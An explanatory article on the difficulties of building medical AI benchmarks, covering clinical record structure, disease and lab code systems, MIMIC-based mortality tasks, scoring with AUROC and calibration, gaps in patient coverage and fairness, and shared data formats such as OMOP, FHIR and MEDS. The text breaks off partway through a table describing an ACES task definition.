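# Why medical AI benchmarks are hard to build: differences in clinical records, disease codes and evaluation tasks

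## What a medical AI benchmark is made of

A medical AI benchmark is a fixed test for comparing AI models on a medical task. It consists of a set of cases (real patient records or cases written by doctors), a question about each case, an answer that counts as correct, and a rule for scoring a model's answers. A hospital needs such a test to choose software that flags patients who may die in intensive care, and a research group needs one to check whether its new method is better. Comparing two models' scores is of little use if the models answered different questions about different patients.

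From 2010, image recognition groups competed on a shared benchmark called ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labelled photographs. The winning error rate fell from about 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016, and because everyone used the same pictures and labels, there was little room to dispute whether newer systems were better. Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2017) cite those figures in *Multitask Learning and Benchmarking with Clinical Time Series Data* and argue that medicine had nothing comparable, because data sets and task definitions varied between studies. Medical benchmarks are harder to build partly because patient records are private, which makes them harder to share than photographs, and their layout depends on the hospital's software. Researchers also have to construct the correct answers from entries that staff made for other reasons, whereas most people can agree on what a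 photograph shows.

### What an electronic health record holds

An electronic health record (EHR) is a hospital's or clinic's digital file on a patient. *Unlocking the Potential of Electronic Health Records for Health Research* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes the EHR system used by hospitals in Calgary, Canada, which has more than 1,000 tables. Some of its data is in structured fields, such as diagnosis codes, laboratory results, drug orders and vital signs (heart rate, blood pressure and so on). The rest is free text: nursing notes, progress reports, and discharge summaries, in which a doctor describes the patient's stay.

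Different people fill in different parts of a clinical record. Doctors order tests and drugs and write most of the long notes, nurses chart vital signs and fluids at the bedside, and the laboratory's system sends in the blood results. A drug may appear twice, once when a doctor prescribes it and again when someone scans the patient's wristband and gives it, and the two entries may not match. Diagnosis codes tend to come last. In the United States, a certified coder reads the chart after the patient has gone home and assigns codes that help set the hospital's payment, as *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software* explains. In French intensive care, the treating doctor does the coding, according to *Reliability of diagnostic coding in intensive care patients*, and the main diagnosis also goes into a funding database.

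Hardly anyone enters clinical data with research in mind, and this affects what gets recorded. *Graph-based signal integration for high-throughput phenotyping* notes that billing rules "are not meant to preserve and encode clinical reality". For example, Lee and colleagues report that depression often goes uncoded when it is mild or the patient feels stigma about it, and that high blood pressure goes uncoded when the patient came in for something else.

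Hospital routines also affect the records. Staff usually draw blood in the early morning so that results are ready for doctors' rounds, and a sample at an odd hour often means that somebody was worried. The hour of a test order therefore predicts death, sometimes better than the result does, according to the review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied the effect of such care processes across 272 types of laboratory test and all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year. A model trained on these records can score well partly by detecting clinicians' worry, which may be useful in the same hospital but may not carry over to one with a different routine.

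The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) is one of three code systems that come up throughout this subject. It is the World Health Organization's catalogue of diseases, which hospitals use for statistics and often for billing. Its eleventh revision has more than 17,000 categories, and 132 countries are at some stage of adopting it, according to WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026). However, much of the data researchers work with still uses the ninth or tenth revision, often in a national version such as Canada's ICD-10-CA.

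SNOMED CT is a much more detailed vocabulary for recording what a clinician found, with more than 360,000 clinical concepts. SNOMED International's *What is SNOMED CT?* reports that more than eighty countries use it and describes its links to other international standards, so researchers often choose it when they translate codes from different systems into one.

LOINC does a similar job for laboratory tests and other observations, so that blood glucose measurements from two laboratories can carry the same identifier. It dates from 1994 and now has more than 112,000 concepts, according to Regenstrief Institute's *LOINC® version 2.83 enhances global health data exchange* (2026).

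### MIMIC, the database behind many benchmarks

Much of the research in this field uses MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, a family of databases from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology helps to prepare and publish them. The data are de-identified, meaning that the team has removed or altered details that could reveal who a patient is. MIMIC-III, the version in most of the examples below, covers more than 40,000 intensive care patients from 2001 to 2012. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers 94,458 intensive care stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022, as well as emergency department patients (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024).

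MIMIC became so popular because researchers can get access to it. They must complete a course on research with human participants and sign an agreement to protect the data, not to share it and not to try to identify anyone (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*). Few hospitals offer similar access. As a result, much of medical AI relies on data from one American hospital, mostly from its intensive care units.

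### Building one benchmark, choice by choice

In 2017, Harutyunyan and colleagues built a benchmark for a task that sounds simple, which is to use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict whether they will die in hospital. They published the code, so readers can see every decision they made.

The data came from MIMIC-III. A team building the same test today could instead use the eICU database, which has 200,859 stays from 208 American hospitals, but those hospitals work in many different ways. It could also use HiRID, which has an entry every two minutes from a single hospital in Bern, Switzerland.

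The next component is the cohort, the set of patients included in the benchmark. MIMIC-III has over 60,000 intensive care stays. The team dropped hospital admissions with several intensive care stays or a transfer between units, because it is hard to say which stay the outcome belongs to, and dropped patients under 18, whose physiology is different. That left 42,276 stays. For the mortality task they also dropped stays of unknown length, stays shorter than 48 hours and stays with no measurements in that window, which left 21,139, or about half. These exclusions are reasonable, but they leave out patients who die on the first day and those who recover quickly. A 24-hour window would include many of them.

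Records must also be converted into inputs for a model. Harutyunyan and colleagues used 17 physiological variables, divided time into regular intervals and kept the last value of each variable in each interval. They filled a missing value with the previous one, or with a preset "normal" value if there was none, and marked which values were measured and which were filled in. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Taxonomies, Training, and Applications of Event Stream Modelling*, argue that putting records on a regular time grid like this loses information and introduces bias. They prefer to keep the record as a timeline of events with their exact times.

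The prediction time is when the model must make its prediction, here 48 hours after the patient arrives in intensive care. Harutyunyan and colleagues note that typical models use only the first 12 to 24 hours. They chose the longer window so the model could detect changes in a patient's condition, and a public competition in 2012 had also used 48 hours. An earlier prediction is harder but leaves more time to act on it.

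The horizon is how far ahead the model predicts. In this task it runs to the end of the hospital stay, whether that comes on day three or day sixty. *Benchmark of Deep Learning Models on Large Healthcare MIMIC Datasets* (2017) uses the same database to predict death over five horizons: in hospital, within two days, within three days, within 30 days of discharge and within a year of discharge. The two-day version works only with 24 hours of data, because after 48 hours the two days are already over. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multi-task Learning and Multi-task Pre-training* (2020) scores models at ten random moments in each patient's stay, rather than at a single time, on whether the patient dies within the next 24 or 48 hours.

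A benchmark also needs a label, the answer that counts as correct. Even when the label is death, researchers have to work it out from the data. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared each patient's date of death with the admission and discharge times and found that 13.23% had died in hospital. Under that definition, a patient who is discharged to a hospice and dies two days later counts as a survivor. Labels that cover deaths after discharge depend on what other records the researchers can get. When the MIMIC team added state death records to MIMIC-IV, the number of intensive care patients with a known date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844.

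For a separate task, recognising 25 conditions, Harutyunyan and colleagues used ICD-9 billing codes as the correct answers. MIMIC-III doesn't record times for these codes, so they can't be used to tell when an illness began, and the team let the model see the entire stay before making a prediction. The model is therefore classifying a finished record, which is rather different from what a doctor needs on the first morning of a stay.

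The split divides patients into those used to train the model and those used to test it. Harutyunyan and colleagues set aside 15% of patients for testing and urged researchers to use that set as rarely as possible. They split by patient rather than by stay because some patients have several stays, and the model could otherwise be tested on patients it was trained on. The 2020 multi-task study also split by patient, with 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. Training on earlier years and testing on later ones would be closer to how a hospital uses a model. This is difficult with MIMIC because its team shifts each patient's dates by a different amount to protect privacy, and MIMIC-IV gives the true period only to within three years.

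### The score

Mortality studies most often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Suppose that a model rates five patients. The two who later died got risks of 0.9 and 0.4. The three who survived got 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each death with each survivor gives six pairs:

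| | Survivor, 0.5 | Survivor, 0.2 | Survivor, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died, 0.9 | right order | right order | right order |
| Died, 0.4 | wrong order | right order | right order |

Five of the six are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

AUROC depends only on the order of the risks. Dividing all five by ten leaves it at 0.83, although the model then gives a 4% chance of death to someone who died. Whether the risks are accurate as probabilities is a separate property, called calibration. Harutyunyan and colleagues checked it with plots but left it out of the formal score. Their neural networks were reasonably well calibrated, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, consistently overestimated the risk of death.

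The AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the outcome is. If the example had ten copies of each survivor, 50 of 60 pairs would be in the right order, which is still 0.83. But an alarm set to go off at a risk of 0.4 would be right two times out of twelve instead of two out of three. For this reason, Harutyunyan and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls as false alarms increase. In another of their tasks, models predicted every hour whether a patient would die within a day. The best model had an AUROC of 0.91, but in a few cases it didn't predict a high risk even in the patient's last hour.

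The size of the test set also matters. The mortality task had 3,236 test stays, or about 430 deaths at the overall death rate, and most of the differences between the models were too small to be statistically significant.

That makes eight choices, counting the inputs. Even two options for each would give 256 different benchmarks, and a paper could call any of them "ICU mortality prediction". This helps explain why other teams have struggled to reproduce published mortality studies.

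### Two meanings of "fair"

Researchers who ask for a fair benchmark may mean one that uses the same patients, data preparation and score for every model. Khaled, Sabir and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health*, call this essential and find that few studies do it.

A fair benchmark may also mean one that represents the patients whom the model will affect. A benchmark can treat every model identically and still leave out whole groups of people. This usually happens unintentionally, when researchers keep only records with enough data. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, looked at 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that those with severe illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. A rule that requires many results therefore favours sicker patients. Acitores Cortina,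 Fatapour and colleagues (2025), in *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records*, report that filtering for "complete data" also skews the racial and ethnic mix. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data*, examine whether the staff whose records make up MIMIC-III measured some demographic groups less often than others. Representing patients well can conflict with comparing models fairly, because complete records allow the cleanest comparison.

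### Four obstacles and three ways to respond

A benchmark that is fair in both senses and covers more than one hospital is hard to build for four reasons. Hospitals code diagnoses differently, so the same label can apply to different groups of patients. Laboratories report the same test under different names and in different units. Research groups define the same task differently. Most records stay inside the hospital that made them for privacy reasons, so outsiders can seldom test anything on them.

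Researchers disagree about what to do. Some want hospitals to convert their records into one shared data format and run published task definitions on them, so that many hospitals can use the same test without sharing their records. Others would rely less on coded records and test models on clinical notes and on cases that experts write for the purpose, an approach that suits large language models (AI models that learn from text and answer in text). Still others think a hospital can learn very little from a score obtained elsewhere, and would have each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it.

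## What benchmarks built on hospital records cover, and what they leave out

Most public benchmarks that use coded hospital records rely on MIMIC, so they mainly test models on adults in intensive care. In an early shared test, the 2012 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge mentioned above, teams predicted deaths in intensive care. Harutyunyan and colleagues chose the 17 variables for their MIMIC-III benchmark from the challenge's list. Their benchmark, published in a journal in 2019, added three more tasks, and later benchmarks copied several of them.

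### Four tasks from one database

Harutyunyan and colleagues expected shared tasks to help medicine as ImageNet had helped image recognition. A common test lets research groups check and try to beat each other's results, and lets newcomers start without negotiating with a hospital for data or finding doctors to define the task. The team also objected to building a separate method for each clinical question. Clinical staff judge a patient's risk of death, likely deterioration, length of stay and diagnoses all at once, and the answers are related. The team therefore built four tasks, the first of which is the mortality task described above.

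The second task is to predict decompensation, a rapid worsening that hospitals try to catch with early warning scores. MIMIC-III doesn't record when a patient starts to get worse, so the team used death within the next 24 hours as a substitute and noted that this differs from the usual meaning. The model makes a prediction every hour from the fourth hour of the stay, which gives 3.4 million predictions, about 2% of them labeled positive. Patients who deteriorate but are saved by staff count as negative.

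In the third task, the model predicts each hour how much longer the patient will stay, choosing among ten ranges from "less than a day" to "more than two weeks". The score is a weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises larger errors more. Models did worst on this task, partly because a three-day stay looks much like a four-day one. When the team simplified the task to predicting whether a stay would last longer than seven days, their best model had an AUROC of 0.84, close to the 0.85 and 0.86 that another group had reported on two larger private data sets.

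Only the fourth task takes its correct answers from billing codes. ICD-9 has thousands of codes, many for variants of the same illness, so the team used the Clinical Classifications Software, a US government scheme that merges codes into broader categories. They kept 25 categories that are common in adult intensive care. Twelve are acute (such as sepsis and stroke), eight are chronic (such as kidney disease), and five are mixed (such as heart failure).

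The best model's average AUROC across the 25 groups was 0.776, with scores ranging from 0.68 for ordinary high blood pressure to 0.91 for stroke. High blood pressure was also the most common condition, labeled in about 42% of stays, so a lack of examples can't explain its low score. One possible reason is that high blood pressure often goes uncoded, so some predictions counted as wrong may be right. The 25 groups include no cancer, mental illness or pregnancy, and even the least common group appears in 4% of stays.

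By 2022, several dozen teams had used the benchmark's code for mortality prediction, according to *Peeking into a black box* (Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard, 2022). However, it didn't become a shared standard for medicine as ImageNet did for image recognition. At about the time it came out, another group published a benchmark on the same database. That one used 20 disease groups instead of 25, patients from the age of 15 instead of 18, and only each patient's first admission, so scores on the two can't be compared.

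### Benchmarks from other hospitals

Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani (2020), in *Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset*, applied the same four tasks to the eICU database. They kept 73,718 adults out of 139,367 patients, partly by requiring at least 15 entries per stay. Their best model predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.87, about the same as on MIMIC-III. Unlike MIMIC-III, eICU includes more than one hospital, but it also covers only intensive care patients.

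Unlike the earlier benchmarks, the next two follow patients across a whole medical centre and are meant to test foundation models. A foundation model first learns general patterns from a large amount of unlabelled data, here the coded histories of many patients, and researchers then adapt it to particular tasks. Such models are attractive in medicine mainly because they may need few labelled examples, which are expensive to produce and scarce for uncommon diseases.

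Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHRSHOT*, released the full coded histories of 6,739 Stanford patients. The average patient has 95 times as many visits as in MIMIC-IV. The benchmark has 15 tasks:

- Three concern hospital operations: a long stay, readmission within 30 days and transfer to intensive care.
- Five concern abnormal laboratory results, such as anaemia or low sodium.
- Six concern a new diagnosis within the next year, such as lupus or pancreatic cancer.
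- One concerns the findings of a chest X-ray.

For each task, a model trains on between 1 and 128 examples with the outcome and the same number without it. The team then measures its AUROC and its area under the precision-recall curve on a fixed set of test patients. They compared a foundation model, trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients, with a simpler method that counts how often each code appears in a patient's history. The foundation model did better in all four groups of tasks with up to 64 examples of each kind. With more examples, the simpler method did better on new diagnoses.

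The largest of these benchmarks, FoMoH, uses the records of about 6.7 million patients at Columbia University's medical centre in New York from 1986 to 2023. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*. Three of its 14 tasks are general outcomes (death in hospital, readmission and a long stay) and the other 11 are diseases. For each disease, the cohort contains only patients who already have risk factors for it. This is closer to the decision a doctor faces, and it makes the task harder because a model can't score well just by separating healthy people from sick ones. The team measured calibration and differences between patient groups as well as the AUROC.

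One study compared six foundation models with conventional methods trained separately for each task. The best foundation models ranked patients better, especially with few labelled examples, but gave less accurate probabilities when examples were scarce. They also offered little advantage on ischaemic stroke and chronic lymphocytic leukaemia, two conditions that affect fewer than 1% of the cohort. A model trained on Stanford's records did worse at Columbia than the same kind of model trained locally, and worse than the conventional methods. Part of the reason may be that Columbia records an average of 118 distinct events per patient per year, while Stanford records 29.

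Newer benchmarks reuse much of this data, so the number of tasks has grown faster than the number of hospitals supplying the records. *HealthAgentBench* (2026) tests AI agents, which carry out multi-step work on a computer, and includes six of EHRSHOT's diagnosis tasks. An agent passes a task only if its AUROC matches or beats that of a simple counting method. *MedUIGym* (2026) pools 150,505 record-based tasks from 17 sources, including prediction, question answering and ordering tests. *EHR Representation Learning with Multi-Granularity Cauchy-Schwarz Contrastive Learning* (November 2026) proposes a new training method and still tests it on EHRSHOT and MIMIC-IV.

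| Benchmark | Source of records | Patients | Tasks | Main scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harutyunyan and colleagues | Intensive care, one Boston hospital (MIMIC-III) | 33,798 | 4: death in hospital, death within 24 hours, remaining stay, 25 disease groups | AUROC; weighted kappa for length of stay |
| Sheikhalishahi and colleagues | Intensive care, 208 US hospitals (eICU) | 73,718 | The same 4 | AUROC; average error in days for length of stay |
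| EHRSHOT, by Wornow and colleagues | All departments, Stanford | 6,739 | 15: operations, laboratory results, new diagnoses, chest X-rays | AUROC and area under the precision-recall curve, with few training examples |
| FoMoH, by Jeanselme and colleagues | All departments, Columbia; also MIMIC-IV | About 6.7 million at Columbia | 14: 3 general outcomes, 11 diseases | AUROC, calibration, gaps between patient groups |
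| *HealthAgentBench*, diagnosis tasks | The EHRSHOT patients | 6,739 | 6 new diagnoses | Pass or fail against a baseline AUROC |

### The gaps in numbers

Wornow and colleagues compared EHRSHOT with 11 earlier benchmarks. Eight of the 11 use MIMIC, and ten consist wholly or mainly of patients from intensive care or the emergency department. The remaining benchmark covers four million patients from the CPRD, a British research database of general practice records, but it has only two tasks and no released code for preparing the data.

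Published studies rely less on Boston data than public benchmarks do. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a review of AI in intensive care, looked at 46 papers that predicted patients' outcomes. Twenty-five used data from a single centre, and only six of those used MIMIC, the Boston database. Many of the other 19 presumably used private data, so other researchers cannot check their results.

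MIMIC also leaves out most of a patient's life, since it records what happens around a hospital admission. *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls it inadequate for testing models on the management of chronic disease. FoMoH gives a rough measure of what is missing. Jeanselme and colleagues wanted to run their tasks on MIMIC-IV too, but used only three of the 11 diseases there because every patient in that database arrived through the emergency department or intensive care.

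Even the broader benchmarks cover little of primary care, where most people see a doctor. Columbia's records include some primary care and Stanford's include clinic visits, but both come from large academic centres. A patient who usually sees a family doctor elsewhere will have gaps in these records. EHRSHOT's longest prediction horizon is one year, which is short for diseases that take decades to develop.

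These benchmarks include almost no children. The eICU benchmark and the one by Harutyunyan and colleagues leave them out. EHRSHOT excludes everyone under 19, although the Stanford repository it comes from includes records from a children's hospital.

Uncommon diseases appear, but in too few patients to support a firm result. EHRSHOT's test set has 40 patients with a new diagnosis of pancreatic cancer, 19 with lupus and 13 with coeliac disease. Each of the 13 coeliac patients has a thirteenth of the weight in the AUROC, so a model that ranks one of them last instead of first could lose nearly 0.08, as much as many of the differences between competing models. Wornow and colleagues list the small patient numbers as a limitation and say they plan to add more patients.

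The benchmarks also cover few countries. All 12 in their comparison use records from the United States, Britain or Switzerland, so a model could lead every benchmark in the table above without being tested on a patient from Africa, Latin America, India or China. Some data from elsewhere is available. *BOBM*, a paper on predicting sepsis, tests its model on a public database of adults with infections at Zigong Fourth People's Hospital in China, but those patients are in intensive care too.

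### What the reviews found

The benchmarks above mostly test models that read coded records. Reviews of large language models found that researchers seldom tested them on patient records. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 in the medical journal *JAMA*. Only 5% used data from real patient care, and most of the others used exam questions or invented cases. About 16% examined fairness, bias or toxicity, and 1.2% examined calibration or uncertainty. One study concerned medical genetics, the specialty that deals with many rare diseases.

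*LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer, higher count. It identified 4,609 studies up to September 2025, of which 1,048, or about 23%, used real patient data. Part of the rise may come from the method, because the two reviews chose and sorted their studies differently. Even so, testing on real data has become much more common in absolute terms. The quality of the evidence has improved less. Only 19 of the 1,048 studies were prospective randomised trials, in which researchers randomly assign patients or clinicians to use the model or not, and at least a quarter of all the studies had fewer than 30 cases.

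Studies that do use real records also cluster in a few specialties. Du, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, found 196 studies from 2023 and 2024 that ran language models on real records and reported measured results. Radiology accounted for 26% of them, oncology for 11% and emergency medicine for 7%. Radiology reports are short and fairly regular in structure, which may make them easier to work with than long hospital charts.

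In *The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models*, Wornow, Xu and colleagues (2023) reviewed more than 80 foundation models trained on clinical text or coded records. Most had learned from small, narrow clinical data sets such as MIMIC-III or from public biomedical text, and their developers had tested them on tasks that reveal little about their usefulness to a hospital. Two years later, Jeanselme and colleagues reported that evaluations were still often limited to one institution, a few tasks with inconsistent definitions, and a single score.

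### Why narrow coverage is unfair to some patients

Narrow coverage can harm a group of patients in two ways. A model has less chance to learn how illness shows up in their records if the training data contains few of them. Poor results for the group are also easy to miss when few of them are in the test data, because those results barely change the overall score. In Harutyunyan and colleagues' mortality task, White patients account for 71% of the stays, Hispanic patients for about 3% and Asian patients for about 2%. In a matching cohort from Stanford, the Hispanic and Asian shares are about 16% and 14%.

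Röösli and colleagues looked for such differences in one of the most widely used models from that benchmark. They rebuilt it from the published code and tested it on the original Boston patients, then on 6,407 intensive care stays at Stanford. At the standard threshold, a predicted risk of 50%, the model flagged only about a quarter of the patients who died in Boston and a fifth of those who died at Stanford, despite respectable-looking AUROCs of 0.861 in Boston and 0.827 at Stanford.

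They then scored the model separately for each group and found differences that the overall AUROC did not show. In Boston, patients on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with very low incomes, died at almost the same rate as privately insured patients (8.5% and 8.3%), but the model's predictions were clearly worse for the Medicaid patients on both the AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve. Predictions were also worse for Black patients than for white patients in Boston, and again at Stanford, where the two groups' death rates were similar.

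It is unclear how much of the gap comes from narrow data. The Boston test set probably includes only about 30 deaths among Black patients, judging by their share of stays and their death rate, so any estimate for them is imprecise. Hispanic and Asian patients were even scarcer in the Boston data but did not show such a large gap, so small numbers can't be the whole explanation. Results for Black patients got worse after the model was trained afresh on Stanford's data, although the test set at that stage was even smaller. Röösli and colleagues point to unequal care as another possible cause. A model trained on records that reflect unequal care will reproduce the inequality however many patients it sees.

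Other work on Boston data reached a milder conclusion. *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* judged the mortality models it examined to be fair, though it found differences between groups in the treatment patients received. It used a newer version of the database, and researchers define fairness in several competing ways, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Both suggest that benchmarks should routinely report scores by group. FoMoH does this, and its foundation models, trained on large and varied populations, showed smaller gaps between groups than conventional methods. Jeanselme and colleagues advise caution about that finding because many patients' records lack the details needed to assign them to a group.

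### The case for narrow benchmarks

Narrow benchmarks are easy to use and check. A researcher with access to MIMIC can download Harutyunyan and colleagues' code and run a test without recruiting a hospital or a panel of doctors. Röösli and colleagues could find the weaknesses of the MIMIC-III model only because its code and data were available, and they reproduced its published AUROC almost exactly (0.861 against 0.862). Outsiders cannot check FoMoH's main results this way because Columbia's hospital cannot share its 6.7 million records for privacy reasons. They can rerun only the smaller MIMIC-IV part.

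Defenders can also say that these benchmarks exist to compare methods, not to approve products. Wornow and colleagues concede that EHRSHOT's tasks may not be the most clinically meaningful, but argue that it still offers a rigorous way to compare technical approaches. Its fixed split between training and test patients helps. Researchers who use MIMIC often choose their own split, and Stanford HAI notes that a fair comparison of two foundation models may then require retraining both from scratch.

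This is a good defence as long as methods rank the same across settings, and the evidence on that is mixed. Neural networks beat simpler models at predicting deaths on both MIMIC-III and eICU. But in EHRSHOT the best method changed with the type of task and the number of examples, and a benchmark limited to deaths and lengths of stay would have missed this. In FoMoH, the conventional methods were among the best calibrated at Columbia and among the worst on MIMIC-IV, which comes from Boston. A research group that tested only on MIMIC-IV would have been wrong about which method gives Columbia's doctors the more reliable probabilities.

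## The case for one shared data format and shared task definitions

A research group that wants to test a method at hospitals in both Boston and New York usually has to rewrite much of its code for the second hospital. Supporters of a shared data format and shared task definitions want researchers to be able to write a test once and run it anywhere. They include OHDSI (Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics), an international research community that maintains a common data model called OMOP, an agreed table layout and vocabulary into which hospitals convert their records. The developers of MEDS, a newer and much simpler format, hold a similar view, and some of them also work on MIMIC.

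### Why researchers can't rerun each other's tests

The argument starts from how rarely anyone can repeat a published result. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched about 2,600 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024 for names of public data sets and links to code. They estimate that 74% of the papers used private data or didn't share code, and that papers on health records shared code least often. A keyword search is crude, but the team also read 30 of the papers and found that only 23% shared code, which fits the estimate.

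Studies that use public data can still be hard to reproduce. Even members of the MIMIC team often could not rebuild the patient groups described in published mortality studies. Shared benchmarks have not solved the problem either. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (Pollet and McDermott, 2026) cites a review which found that few of the studies citing the benchmark by Harutyunyan and colleagues, or a similar one, had set-ups similar enough to compare directly.

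In *MEDS & OHDSI*, a May 2026 talk to the OHDSI community, Matthew McDermott, who leads the MEDS project at Columbia, framed the problem as a new colleague's question about which model to build for their hospital's data. He argues that answering it takes evidence from similar data and similar tasks. A benchmark from one Boston hospital can't provide that for a children's clinic. Hospitals can seldom pool their records, so the remaining option is to send the test to each hospital. For that to work, the records need a predictable layout, and the task has to be written as instructions a computer can carry out, because a paragraph in a methods section leaves too much open to interpretation.

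### One creatinine result in three standards

Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, so a rising level is a sign that they are failing. Suppose the laboratory at MIMIC's hospital measures a patient's blood creatinine as 1.4 milligrams per decilitre at 06:10. MIMIC records the result under item number 50912, which has no meaning at any other hospital.

OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) has 40 tables with 400 fields, according to MIT Jameel Clinic's *Health AI Has a Standards Problem. Researchers Want to Fix It*. The creatinine result goes into the table for measurements. Whoever converts the data must replace item 50912 with OMOP's standard concept for creatinine in serum or plasma, which comes from LOINC, and replace "mg/dL" with the standard concept for that unit. A diagnosis would go into a different table, usually with a SNOMED CT concept.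 A researcher in another country can then search for all creatinine results above a certain level and find this one without knowing about item 50912.

The standards body HL7 designed FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) for a different purpose, which is to let hospital systems and apps exchange data, for example to show a doctor a patient's latest results. The creatinine result becomes an Observation, a small package of data that records the patient, the time, the value, the unit and a code, which can be the LOINC code, the local code or both. This format suits requests about one patient better than reading a million records. Even for single patients, the review *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* reports that limits on FHIR requests slow down real-time exchange.

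Hospitals already use FHIR for something close to a shared task definition. HL7's *eCQM QICore Content Implementation Guide* (2026) contains a kidney injury measure, written as code, that American hospitals can run on their own records. It selects adults who stayed at least 48 hours, excludes those with obstetric conditions, and checks for a creatinine rise of 0.3 or more above the lowest value in 24 hours. The US government's eCQI Resource Center describes the accompanying list of codes that count as a blood creatinine test.

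MEDS, the Medical Event Data Standard, is the simplest of these formats. *Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*, a 2024 workshop paper by Arnrich, Choi and colleagues, introduced it as a minimal layer between a hospital's data and a model's code. The whole record becomes one long table, sorted by patient and time, with a row for each event. The main columns are the patient, the time, a code and a numeric value. The current version, described in MEDS's *Medical Event Data Standard*, also has an optional text column. The creatinine row would hold the patient's number, 06:10 on that date, the code "LAB//50912//mg/dL" and the value 1.4. Something that lasts, such as a drug infusion, takes two rows, one for its start and one for its end.

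| Standard | Built for | Where the result goes | What identifies it as creatinine |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMOP | Research across many hospitals | A row in the measurement table | A standard concept taken from LOINC |
| FHIR | Exchange between hospital systems | A package of data called an Observation | A LOINC code, a local code or both |
| MEDS | Training and testing AI models | A row in the patient's timeline | The hospital's own code, 50912 |

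Hospitals can use more than one format. *An AI Implementation Science Study to Improve Trustworthy Data* (2025) describes a large healthcare system that combines its data with FHIR and standardises it with OMOP. *Getting ready for the European Health Data Space (EHDS)* lists both among the key standards for research under the European Union's new rules on sharing health data. Anyone can also compare MEDS and OMOP on the same 100 MIMIC patients. Van de Water, Steinberg and colleagues (2025) published this sample for free in *MIMIC-IV demo data in the Medical Event Data Standard (MEDS)*, and another team had already converted it to OMOP.

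### Shared meaning or shared shape

OMOP standardises what the entries mean, while MEDS standardises only their format and leaves the local codes in place. According to the MEDS documentation, users should assume that codes are specific to the institution unless they learn otherwise. Only birth and death have fixed codes. A separate file can link local codes to LOINC or other vocabularies, but the links are not guaranteed to be complete.

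This choice was deliberate, because translating every code takes a lot of work and introduces errors, and a model that trains and makes predictions in a single hospital doesn't need it. Such a model can learn that a rising value under code 50912 often comes before dialysis without knowing that another hospital uses a different code for the same test. It also tends to use the entire record. MIT Jameel Clinic contrasts traditional medical statistics, which uses a modest number of selected variables, with foundation models that take in every diagnosis, result and drug. With OMOP, a hospital would have to translate all of these before training could start. In MIMIC-IV, that means 148,193 distinct codes, by Pollet and McDermott's count.

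The test still needs shared meaning, at least for the label. If the task is to predict whether a patient will need dialysis within two days, somebody has to decide which entries count as dialysis. One hospital may have a procedure code for it, while in another the best sign may be a nurse's entry about the dialysis machine. Each MEDS data set therefore needs a file of "predicates", which are named conditions that an event either meets or doesn't. For the MIMIC-IV sample, a MEDS tutorial defines an intensive care admission as any event whose code begins with "ICU_ADMISSION//". This means somebody has to translate only the few concepts that a task uses, rather than a hospital's whole vocabulary.

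The drawback is that twenty hospitals may define dialysis in twenty slightly different ways. OMOP also depends on local staff to match each hospital's codes to standard ones, but the standard codes come from a public list with agreed definitions. Marfoglia, Jhee and Coulet (2026), in *Clinical Data Goes MEDS?*, object that MEDS is only a data format and doesn't state what its codes mean. They propose an extra layer that links the codes to LOINC, SNOMED CT and other vocabularies, and they tried it on 10,000 synthetic patients with a ruptured brain aneurysm and on part of MIMIC-IV. They checked that the converted data followed the layer's rules, but not whether the layer made results from two hospitals easier to compare.

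### Writing a task as a file

Xu, Gallifant and colleagues (2024), in *ACES*, built the tool that MEDS users rely on to define tasks. ACES stands for Automatic Cohort Extraction System. It separates the local predicates from the rest of the definition, which is the same for every hospital. The shared part starts with a trigger, the event that makes a patient a candidate for the task. Around the trigger it places windows, which are stretches of time in the patient's record, and sets rules about what must or must not happen in each one. These rules do the work of exclusion criteria. The team's main example predicts death in hospital:

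| Part | Definition |
|---|---|
| Predicates (local) | The codes that mean admission, discharge and death at this hospital |
| Trigger | Any hospital admission |
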